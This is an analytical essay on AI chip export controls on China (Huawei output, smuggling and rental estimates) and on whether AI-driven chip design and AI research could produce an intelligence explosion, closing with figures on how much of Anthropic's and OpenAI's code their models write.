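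A supplier's ability to refuse the government offers weaker protection against domestic surveillance, because an agency can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a few chips of its own. The law is then the main limit on mass reading of messages, which is why the phrase "any lawful purpose" mattered so much in the dispute. Legislators wrote many surveillance rules when the cost of human readers prevented most surveillance, but AI can now do the reading without them.

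## Chip export controls on China: a test of how much computing power matters

American companies design nearly all of the best AI chips, so the United States government can decide who may buy them, even though it owns few itself. Since October 2022 it has tried to keep the fastest ones out of China. The policy is based on the assumption that a country with less computing power will have weaker AI.

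The policy began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced chips to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. In a second rule of the same name (2023), the bureau added that AI models trained on such chips can help with all of these.

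### What the rules measure

The 2022 rule gives each chip a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits.

A chip needed a licence for export to China if it scored at least 4,800 for computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing. A chip that performed 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, therefore scored 4,800. Officials would normally refuse the licence.

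Nvidia's A100 was just over the limit, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The H100 scored about 15,800. For China, Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Good software can hide part of the delay from slower links. For about a year, Chinese developers could therefore legally buy chips with nearly all of the H100's speed.

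The bureau closed this gap in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip. A score of 4,800 was now enough to require a licence. Small, dense chips needed one at lower scores, because otherwise buyers could have combined many of them to get the same computing power. The new rule also covered chips going to Chinese-owned companies in other countries.

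Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only 2,368, or 15% of the H100's score. But it read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35, so it was good for inference but poor for training. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and relented in July, but China then restricted imports of it.

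In December 2024, another rule restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold separately, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes. That rule has probably hurt Chinese chip makers more than any limit on finished chips.

### The H200, approved and then refused

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same score as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped that controlled sales would slow China's development of its own chips while newer generations remained unavailable to China. McGuire replied in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was falling behind.

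Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 exports that took effect in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers for domestic use. Every chip had to pass through the United States for independent testing, where the government collected a 25% tariff.

In July an official told Congress that exports had so far been "minimal". They then rose to a modest level. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, that would be 70,000 to 100,000 chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese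 internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips, while some 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. The American and Chinese governments have both held back the H200 at different times, so American policy only partly explains why so few arrived.

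### Huawei's chips

Epoch AI compared Huawei's production with Nvidia's. The figures for 2026 are median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit speed of a leading chip, trillions of operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 4 (950DT version) | 8 (B300) |
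| Transistors per square millimetre, best process | 113 million | 224 million |

Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or at most about 6% if the estimates err in Huawei's favour. The comparison leaves out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, but also American ones, such as Google.

One cause is the manufacturing process. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, has to print fine patterns in several passes on older machines. This is slow and produces more defects. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, which is probably why Huawei shrank each of the chip's two dies from about 665 square millimetres to 400.

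Memory is currently the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rule, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year, about 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 use a slower type, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output.

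Huawei does better on inference. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 at $40,000. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Training is harder, partly because Huawei's software is less mature. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to Nvidia's chips.

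The data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses these chips, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of what Colossus 2 had in June. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates this from satellite images of cooling equipment, company statements and the chips that were available when each building opened. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt, compared with 1,175 at Colossus 2, so Huawei needs almost two and a half times as much electricity for the same amount of computing.

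Horinger grew more than fourfold between June 2025 and August 2026, as fast as the record for the world's largest site. But Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would mean a doubling time of nearly two years. The site is a poor measure of China as a whole because much of the country's computing power comes from American chips.

### Measuring the smuggling

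Customs services record a shipment between two countries twice, once as an export and once as an import. Epoch AI compared the two records for servers sent from Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025. China recorded imports of $3.8 billion, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion, $3.2 billion less. Smugglers have more reason to disguise a shipment when it leaves Malaysia, where American rules still apply to the chips, than when it arrives in China, where selling them is legal.

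This discrepancy suggests smuggling but does not measure it. Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, for example when goods travel through a third country or the two customs services classify them differently. The category also includes servers without restricted chips. The method can also undercount, because it misses anything that smugglers disguise at both ends or send by another route. At the prices in known smuggling cases, about $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents.

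For smuggling by all routes up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and press investigations describe about 282,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduces this number for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it for undetected cases, on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result is 530,000.
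- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who import directly. The result is 700,000, but the assumed sales of a single vendor range from about 200 chips a year to 12,000.

Two cases make up almost 90% of the 282,000. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found about 86,000 at its sites, and nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 went. The detection rate is also unknown. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and that range alone changes the result eightfold.

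Despite this uncertainty, smuggling was clearly a major source of China's AI chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate for smuggled chips brings the total to a little under 2 million, or about 9% of the world's AI computing power. That is a better estimate of the national gap than Horinger's 7% or Huawei's 4%, but it still leaves out chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

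### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies that could not import a chip could usually rent one. The Commerce Department had long advised that export rules do not cover providing computing power as a service. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built models on Nvidia servers there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarises. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as sales to China fell.

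A rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to end this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese-owned company access to chips with a combined score of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 750 H100s. In 100 days at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, these would complete about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. The limit therefore allows research and the training of small models, but is too low for a frontier training run.

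The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one.

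Rented computing may have been the largest gap in the controls. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, as The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports. At $40,000 per B300, that revenue would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, about three to four times Huawei's output in 2026. The true number is lower because some of the revenue is for networking equipment and some affected customers are not Chinese. Nvidia expects no loss, since other buyers are waiting. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

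### How far behind the models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, about four months behind the best closed ones in overall capability. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in cyber tasks, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two figures measure different skills, so they do not show that the gap is growing.

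The comparisons between open-weight and closed models also do not directly compare China with the United States. Some open-weight models are American, and Chinese companies may keep their best models closed, so the national gap could be smaller. It could also be larger, because American companies use models internally before releasing them. Developers can tune a model to score well on popular tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is in practical work. A lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the comparisons use, does not measure how many people a country can serve with its models.

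China has about a tenth of the computing power, but even a tenfold shortage should put a developer with equally good methods only 8 to 13 months behind. Each e-fold increase in training compute adds 4 to 6.5 ECI points, so a developer with a tenth of the compute would score 9 to 15 points lower, and the frontier advances 14 points a year. The observed lag of four months is shorter, and corresponds to only a two- or threefold disadvantage in training compute.

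A national total is also a poor guide to the size of any single training run. In theory, Horinger alone could match Grok 4's training compute in about 90 days at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows why that estimate is optimistic, but China has enough American chips for several runs of that size. A shortage would first limit how many companies can attempt such a run, how many experiments they can do beforehand and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

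### Why the lag is small

Developers who cannot buy more chips have a strong incentive to use the ones they have more efficiently. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the shortage with the growing use of Chinese open-weight models that need little computing power. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6*ND* formula, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. It did better than the original GPT-4 on standard tests, but it came out 21 months later. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves almost sevenfold in that time, so DeepSeek kept up with the general trend but did not beat it.

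OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI has an interest in making this accusation. A developer that relies on distillation has to wait for the original model to come out, which would produce a short, steady lag like the one observed between American and Chinese models. Companies can also learn from published research without copying anything. The lag alone is not enough to determine how much distillation or published research contributes.

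**Access to American chips** is the explanation with the most physical evidence. A recent study, described in The Indian Express, found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. But the patterns cannot show whether any such chips were smuggled into China or rented in a country such as Malaysia, and renting appeared to be legal until November 2026.

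Chips last for years, so controls on new ones take a long time to reduce a country's stock relative to everyone else's. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites. The policy's supporters can therefore argue that its main effects are still to come.

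The next two years should help to distinguish between these explanations, because Huawei's stock of foreign memory is running out and the new rule should reduce renting. If access and delay have kept China's lag small, it should grow in 2027 and 2028. If the lag stays at a few months even though smuggling and renting fall, efficiency and learning from others must matter more. So far the controls have made computing power expensive and inconvenient to get, but they have not cut it off, and the results are compatible with a large role for hardware.

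### A gap in use, and the "AI Plus" plan

The shortage may also affect deployment more than the models, because more use requires more inference compute. Huawei decided to build half of its 2026 chips with slower memory, for the part of inference that tolerates it best, which suggests that faster memory is scarce.

Figures from mid-2025 fit this explanation. China's National Data Administration reported that the country used over 30 trillion tokens a day, while Google processed about 980 trillion a month, or 32 trillion a day. One American company was handling about as many tokens as all of China, although Google serves users worldwide and the two probably counted tokens differently.

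The Chinese government has made deployment a goal in itself. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, published the "AI Plus" plan, which calls for using AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its target is for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The plan does not define this rate, so officials could meet the target by counting people who have a chatbot on their phones, or miss it by counting only factories that have changed how they work. The token figures predate the plan, so they can serve only as a baseline for judging it.

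An older programme, "East Data, West Compute", puts data centres in western and northern regions with cheap electricity, including Horinger. It aimed for a national capacity of 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic by 2025, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025). Filling the data centres has been harder than building them. Epoch AI cites a rack occupancy of about 76% in the Horinger area.

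Beijing's wish to be independent of American suppliers works against its deployment targets in the short run. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would have increased China's computing power at the end of 2025 by almost a third. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese regulators discussed tying imports to purchases of domestic chips, which would guarantee Huawei customers while its chips are still worse. Whether this approach succeeds depends on how fast Chinese memory production grows. In the meantime, companies have to deploy AI with fewer chips than they could have had.

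## AI that designs chips: does Moore's law support an intelligence explosion?

Human engineers designed the chips in the last section. They use a lot of software but make the main decisions. If AI systems took over that work, faster chips would let them design the next chips more quickly, so hardware could speed up its own improvement. This idea combines an argument about intelligence from the 1960s with one about computing speed from the 1980s.

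### Good's argument

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, made the first argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), a paper usually dated to 1965. It has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
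3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. These would design better ones in turn, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

This alone does not establish an intelligence explosion, because each machine could improve on its designer by less than the last one did. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing premise with his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point.

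Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He argued that a relatively small difference in design ability separated designing a computer from designing nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. Both objections seem right. A better test needs decades of data on how much progress a given amount of research produces, and few technologies have a longer or better-measured record than computer chips.

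### Researchers who run on their own chips

Ray Solomonoff, another founder of AI research, gave the hardware version of the argument. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubled every four years, and that the pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once AI systems could do the same work, money could buy more computer scientists:

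d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

Here *c* is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, and *x* is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. *R* is yearly spending on AI researchers, on a scale where 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in a year at starting prices. The constant 0.173 is ln 2 divided by 4, which gives the four-year doubling while *c* stays at 1.

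Cheaper computing adds researchers, and more researchers speed up the fall in its price. In these equations *c* reaches infinity after about 4.6 years if the budget *R* is 1, and after about 21.5 years if *R* is only 0.01, so a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times longer. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down. He still thought that the research community could grow a hundredfold in about 11 years at an *R* of 0.1. He admitted that his equations needed a supply of radically new hardware technologies, and that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

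Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) gives a simpler version. If human researchers double computing speed every 18 months, researchers who run on the new chips need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third, so speed becomes infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky does not trust these numbers either. He concludes only that chip progress depends on the researchers, so it should speed up if they do. He once asked Kurzweil why his curve continued at the same rate after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a brain. Kurzweil suggested that progress might get harder at the same rate as machines got more intelligent, but Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should match.

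Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from Good's intelligence explosion, because machines could become much faster without becoming any cleverer. He doubts that hardware curves can predict when human-level AI will arrive, since he thinks the main obstacle is software. The speed explosion could begin only after somebody overcame that obstacle.

### Exponential growth is not an explosion

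In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten pointed out on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, that a savings account paying 1% interest grows exponentially but never makes its owner suddenly rich. Computing power has grown much faster, about ten-billion-fold, yet its effects on society have been gradual. People want computing for what it helps them get, such as better health, and each doubling helps less than the one before.

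Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but the explosions in Solomonoff's and Yudkowsky's calculations come from hyperbolic growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. In one of Bostrom's models, which Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Over sixty years of Moore's law, by contrast, the doubling time has stayed near two years or lengthened. The law can therefore support the case for an explosion only indirectly, as evidence about the return to research.

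Hyperbolic curves have a poor record in forecasting. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. It fitted the earlier data well, but population growth slowed soon afterwards.

### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubting that machine intelligence could grow fast enough for long enough:

- The claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.
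- Good ideas become harder to find as a field advances.
- One slow step can hold up the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find has the best data. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. For chips, he relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad thinks using AI researchers would not remove this difficulty, because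 it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

He is right about that, but the conclusion depends on how fast the difficulty rises compared with the supply of research. We can compare the two using the same data.

### The numbers, worked both ways

Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or 21.5 times in all. Research effort grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. With continuous compounding, transistor counts grew about 35% a year (equivalent to the 1.41-fold annual growth used earlier) and research effort about 7%. The return to research, which is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, was therefore about 5.

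A model that Jones developed in the 1990s, similar to the research equation of Whitfill and colleagues, turns this ratio into a forecast:

growth rate of *T* = *a* × *E* × *T*^(−*b*)

*T* is the level of the technology, measured here in transistors per chip. *E* is research effort, and *a* is a constant. The exponent *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* were zero, a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever.

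As in their equation, growth is steady only if effort grows as fast as the difficulty, *T*^*b*. So *b* is 7/35, or 0.2, one divided by the return to research. Each doubling of *T* then makes the next doubling 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15 times as hard.

Everything now depends on what happens to effort. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first one takes 24.

| Doubling | Fixed number of researchers | Effort up 15% per doubling, as in the past | Effort doubles with the technology | The same, if ideas did not get harder |
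|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 27.6 | 24 | 13.8 | 12 |
| Third | 31.7 | 24 | 7.9 | 6 |
| Fourth | 36.4 | 24 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Fifth | 41.8 | 24 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last. If effort instead grows in proportion to computing power, each doubling makes the next 1.15 times as hard but also supplies twice the effort, so the next takes 1.15/2, or 57%, as long. The infinite series of doublings would then take 4.7 years in total, compared with 4 years if the difficulty did not grow. Growing difficulty, Thorstad's best-documented objection, therefore delays the explosion by only about eight months.

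His figures therefore show that human researchers could not have kept up Moore's law without large increases in effort, but not that a loop of self-improving hardware would slow down. The loop would slow down only if *b* were above 1, meaning a return to research below 1, and the historical return was five times that threshold. Yudkowsky similarly argues that any difficulty curve steep enough to prevent acceleration would also imply, wrongly, that human engineers could never have kept up exponential progress. He adds that it would be a strange coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as AI systems began to do the work.

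The calculation also bears on Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom, who assumed that the effort needed for each additional unit of capability is inversely proportional to the capability already reached. Thorstad answers that the evidence points to rising difficulty, which is true of the effort needed for each *doubling*. That effort rose 18-fold, but transistor counts grew about 3-million-fold, so the effort for each additional *transistor* fell more than 100,000-fold. In the Jones model it falls as *T*^(−0.8), fairly close to Bostrom's *T*^(−1). For hardware, Bostrom was wrong that effort had stayed constant but nearly right about how the effort per transistor falls as the count grows. His argument also requires intelligence to grow in step with hardware, and Thorstad has a better case against that.

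### Whether faster chips mean more research

The table's columns that show accelerating growth are based on the assumption that doubling computing power doubles research effort. Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Felten found the same in chess, and argues that if the ability to design machines follows this pattern, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

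Part of this finding comes from the choice of scale. On the Elo scale for chess, a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. Every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential curve in odds. Chalmers concedes that there will almost always be some scale on which an intelligence explosion disappears. Neither scale measures how much chip progress the additional computing power produces, which is the important quantity here.

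The speed version avoids some of this difficulty. An AI system on a chip twice as fast can work through twice as many designs in a week, even if it is no cleverer. Suppose instead that a system gets one unit cleverer with each doubling of computing power, and that each doubling adds research effort equal to half the original amount. Effort goes from 1 to 1.5, 2, 2.5 and so on, while the effort needed to keep the old pace rises by 15% each time. Progress speeds up for five doublings, until it is about 1.75 times as fast as at the start, and then slows down again. No existing data can rule out a large acceleration of this kind, which falls far short of an explosion.

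Making researchers think faster probably helps more than adding researchers who think at the same speed. Yudkowsky argues that a hundred people working for one year usually achieve less than ten people working for ten years. Solomonoff thought that making one machine *n* times as powerful would multiply its scientific output by much more than *n*, because its parts communicate far better than people do. If so, research effort could grow faster than computing power. But both were reasoning from general principles, without measurements of AI systems doing research.

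### Factories and experiments

The model also treats all research effort as thinking. Bloom and colleagues estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so their 18-fold increase includes spending on laboratories, test chips and machines. An AI system that replaces the engineers still needs these, and needs them sooner.

According to Rock's law, named after the investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The transistor count doubles about twice in that time, so a factory for the next chip generation costs about 1.4 times as much as the last. In the table's third column of times, where effort doubles with the technology, the factory for the fifth doubling would cost four times as much as the one for the first. By then, the industry would also need a new factory every 2.6 months instead of every 24. Yearly spending on factories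 would therefore rise to about 37 times its starting level within four and a half years. AI might make factories cheaper, but it would have to do so almost immediately.

**Construction.** TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. The accelerating column goes through three or four doublings in about the same time. New designs do not always need a new manufacturing process. Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 did not, but most of the gain came from using twice as much silicon, which also has to be manufactured.

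Engineers develop a new chip manufacturing process by learning from many rounds of test wafers. A silicon wafer spends roughly three months in the factory, so even a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster has to wait for the results.

Thorstad borrows a rule from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues for calculating the effect of such delays. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit and one tenth cannot be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Suppose that half of a 24-month chip generation consists of work that nobody can hurry. As the thinking gets faster, the doubling time falls towards 12 months but never below it. Growth then remains exponential, so there is no runaway, but computing power would increase about a thousandfold in ten years instead of 32-fold.

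Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor explains why a high return to research does not by itself make a feedback loop fast. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction sustained itself. It doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from fission products that took time to decay. At the same ratio without these delayed neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Chip factories similarly slow a loop that runs through hardware, but in Yudkowsky's explosive scenario the AI at first improves itself without waiting for new factories.

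### Physical limits

Thorstad notes that the smallest features of transistors are only about ten times the size of an atom, and that most experts he cites expect Moore's law to end this decade or think it already has. Shrinking does have a physical limit, but the slowdown so far is too small to bring the return to research below 1. Transistors per die in Nvidia's chips doubled every three years between 2017 and 2024, or about 23% growth a year. If research effort still grew 7% a year, the return was a little over 3. The argument could still fail if the return falls abruptly when transistors stop shrinking, which cannot be predicted from a long-run average.

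Defenders reply that computing can continue to improve after transistors stop shrinking. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, concludes that computers are still far from the physical limits on processing speed. Yudkowsky compares computers with the brain, whose signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and estimates that physics would allow thought at least a million times as fast as ours. At that speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. These arguments show that computers could become faster, but not how long engineers would need to find a suitable technology and build the factories.

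Chalmers's *The Singularity: A Reply* also argues that an explosion does not have to go on forever. Even if AI systems never got much cleverer than people, a being that achieved in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists achieved in years would be far beyond us. The proportionality thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach that point. This is a fair reply to critics who object only to the idea of infinite growth, but it leaves open how many generations the hardware can supply, and how fast.

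Other defenders, such as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), argue for an intelligence explosion without assuming that Moore's law continues. Researchers can also calculate the same ratio of technology growth to research growth for AI software, which needs no factories.

### What AI does in chip design now

Chip designers have used automatic tools for decades, because nobody could place billions of transistors by hand. Machine learning has recently taken over some steps where engineers still relied on experience.

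The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. It places large components, such as blocks of memory, on the surface of a chip. A neural network positions them one after another and is trained by reinforcement learning to improve a score based on the length of the wiring, how crowded it is and how densely the parts are packed. Google reported that AlphaChip produced, in under six hours, layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, who could need months.

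Other researchers disputed this. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method as far as it could from what Google had published. In 2023 it reported that the rebuilt method often did worse than simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that help. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the group had not first trained the network on earlier chips and had used much less computing power. These are serious departures from the original method. But outsiders cannot repeat Google's comparison because its chip designs are secret, so the claim that AlphaChip beats the best conventional software remains unproven.

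Google said that AlphaChip placed 25 blocks of its 2024 Trillium chip, with wiring 6.2% shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts. Shorter wires save some energy and time. Even if they made the whole chip 6.2% faster, which is far too generous an assumption, the gain would equal about two months of progress at the long-run growth rate of 41% a year in chip speed per dollar.

Nvidia has published results on using AI to design smaller parts of chips. In 2022 it said that its H100 contained nearly 13,000 circuits designed by AI, and that one adder designed this way was 25% smaller than an equally fast one designed with standard tools. Nvidia's Bill Dally said the same year that moving the company's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process had taken about ten people most of a year, and that an AI system could now do most of the work in a few days on a couple of GPUs.

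AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works on computer programs more generally. A Gemini model proposes changes to a program, software tests each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. The company reported these results:

- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.
- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up an important part of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.
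- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and Google adopted it for a coming TPU.

At growth of 41% a year, the 0.7% saving equals about a week of hardware progress and the 1% saving about eleven days. These savings are valuable to Google because its fleet is so large, but it can make each of them only once. To maintain even the historical pace without hiring anyone, AI would have to raise total research effort by about 15% for every doubling of the transistor count. If AI instead doubled every chip researcher's output once and then stopped improving, progress would be twice as fast at first, but the growing difficulty of the research would cancel the advantage after five doublings.

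Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design so that AI and its hardware can improve each other faster. In January 2026, about two months after its public launch, the company raised money at a valuation of $4 billion. That valuation is evidence of investors' hopes, not of faster chips. AlphaEvolve's two measured savings both came from software changes on machines Google already owned, so Google could benefit without waiting for new chips to be made.

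## AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI: how much the models now do

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that their models now do a large part of their AI research. Unlike chip design, this research does not depend on new factories. Nearly all the figures come from the two companies, and most measure activity, such as lines of code, rather than progress. The main outside check is METR's estimate, from November 2026, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

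### Who writes the code

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The company counts only production code that it can trace to Claude. The figure is probably too low, because the tracing has gaps and software generates some of the other lines automatically. OpenAI's president has also put the share at 80% for his company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code*.

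In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

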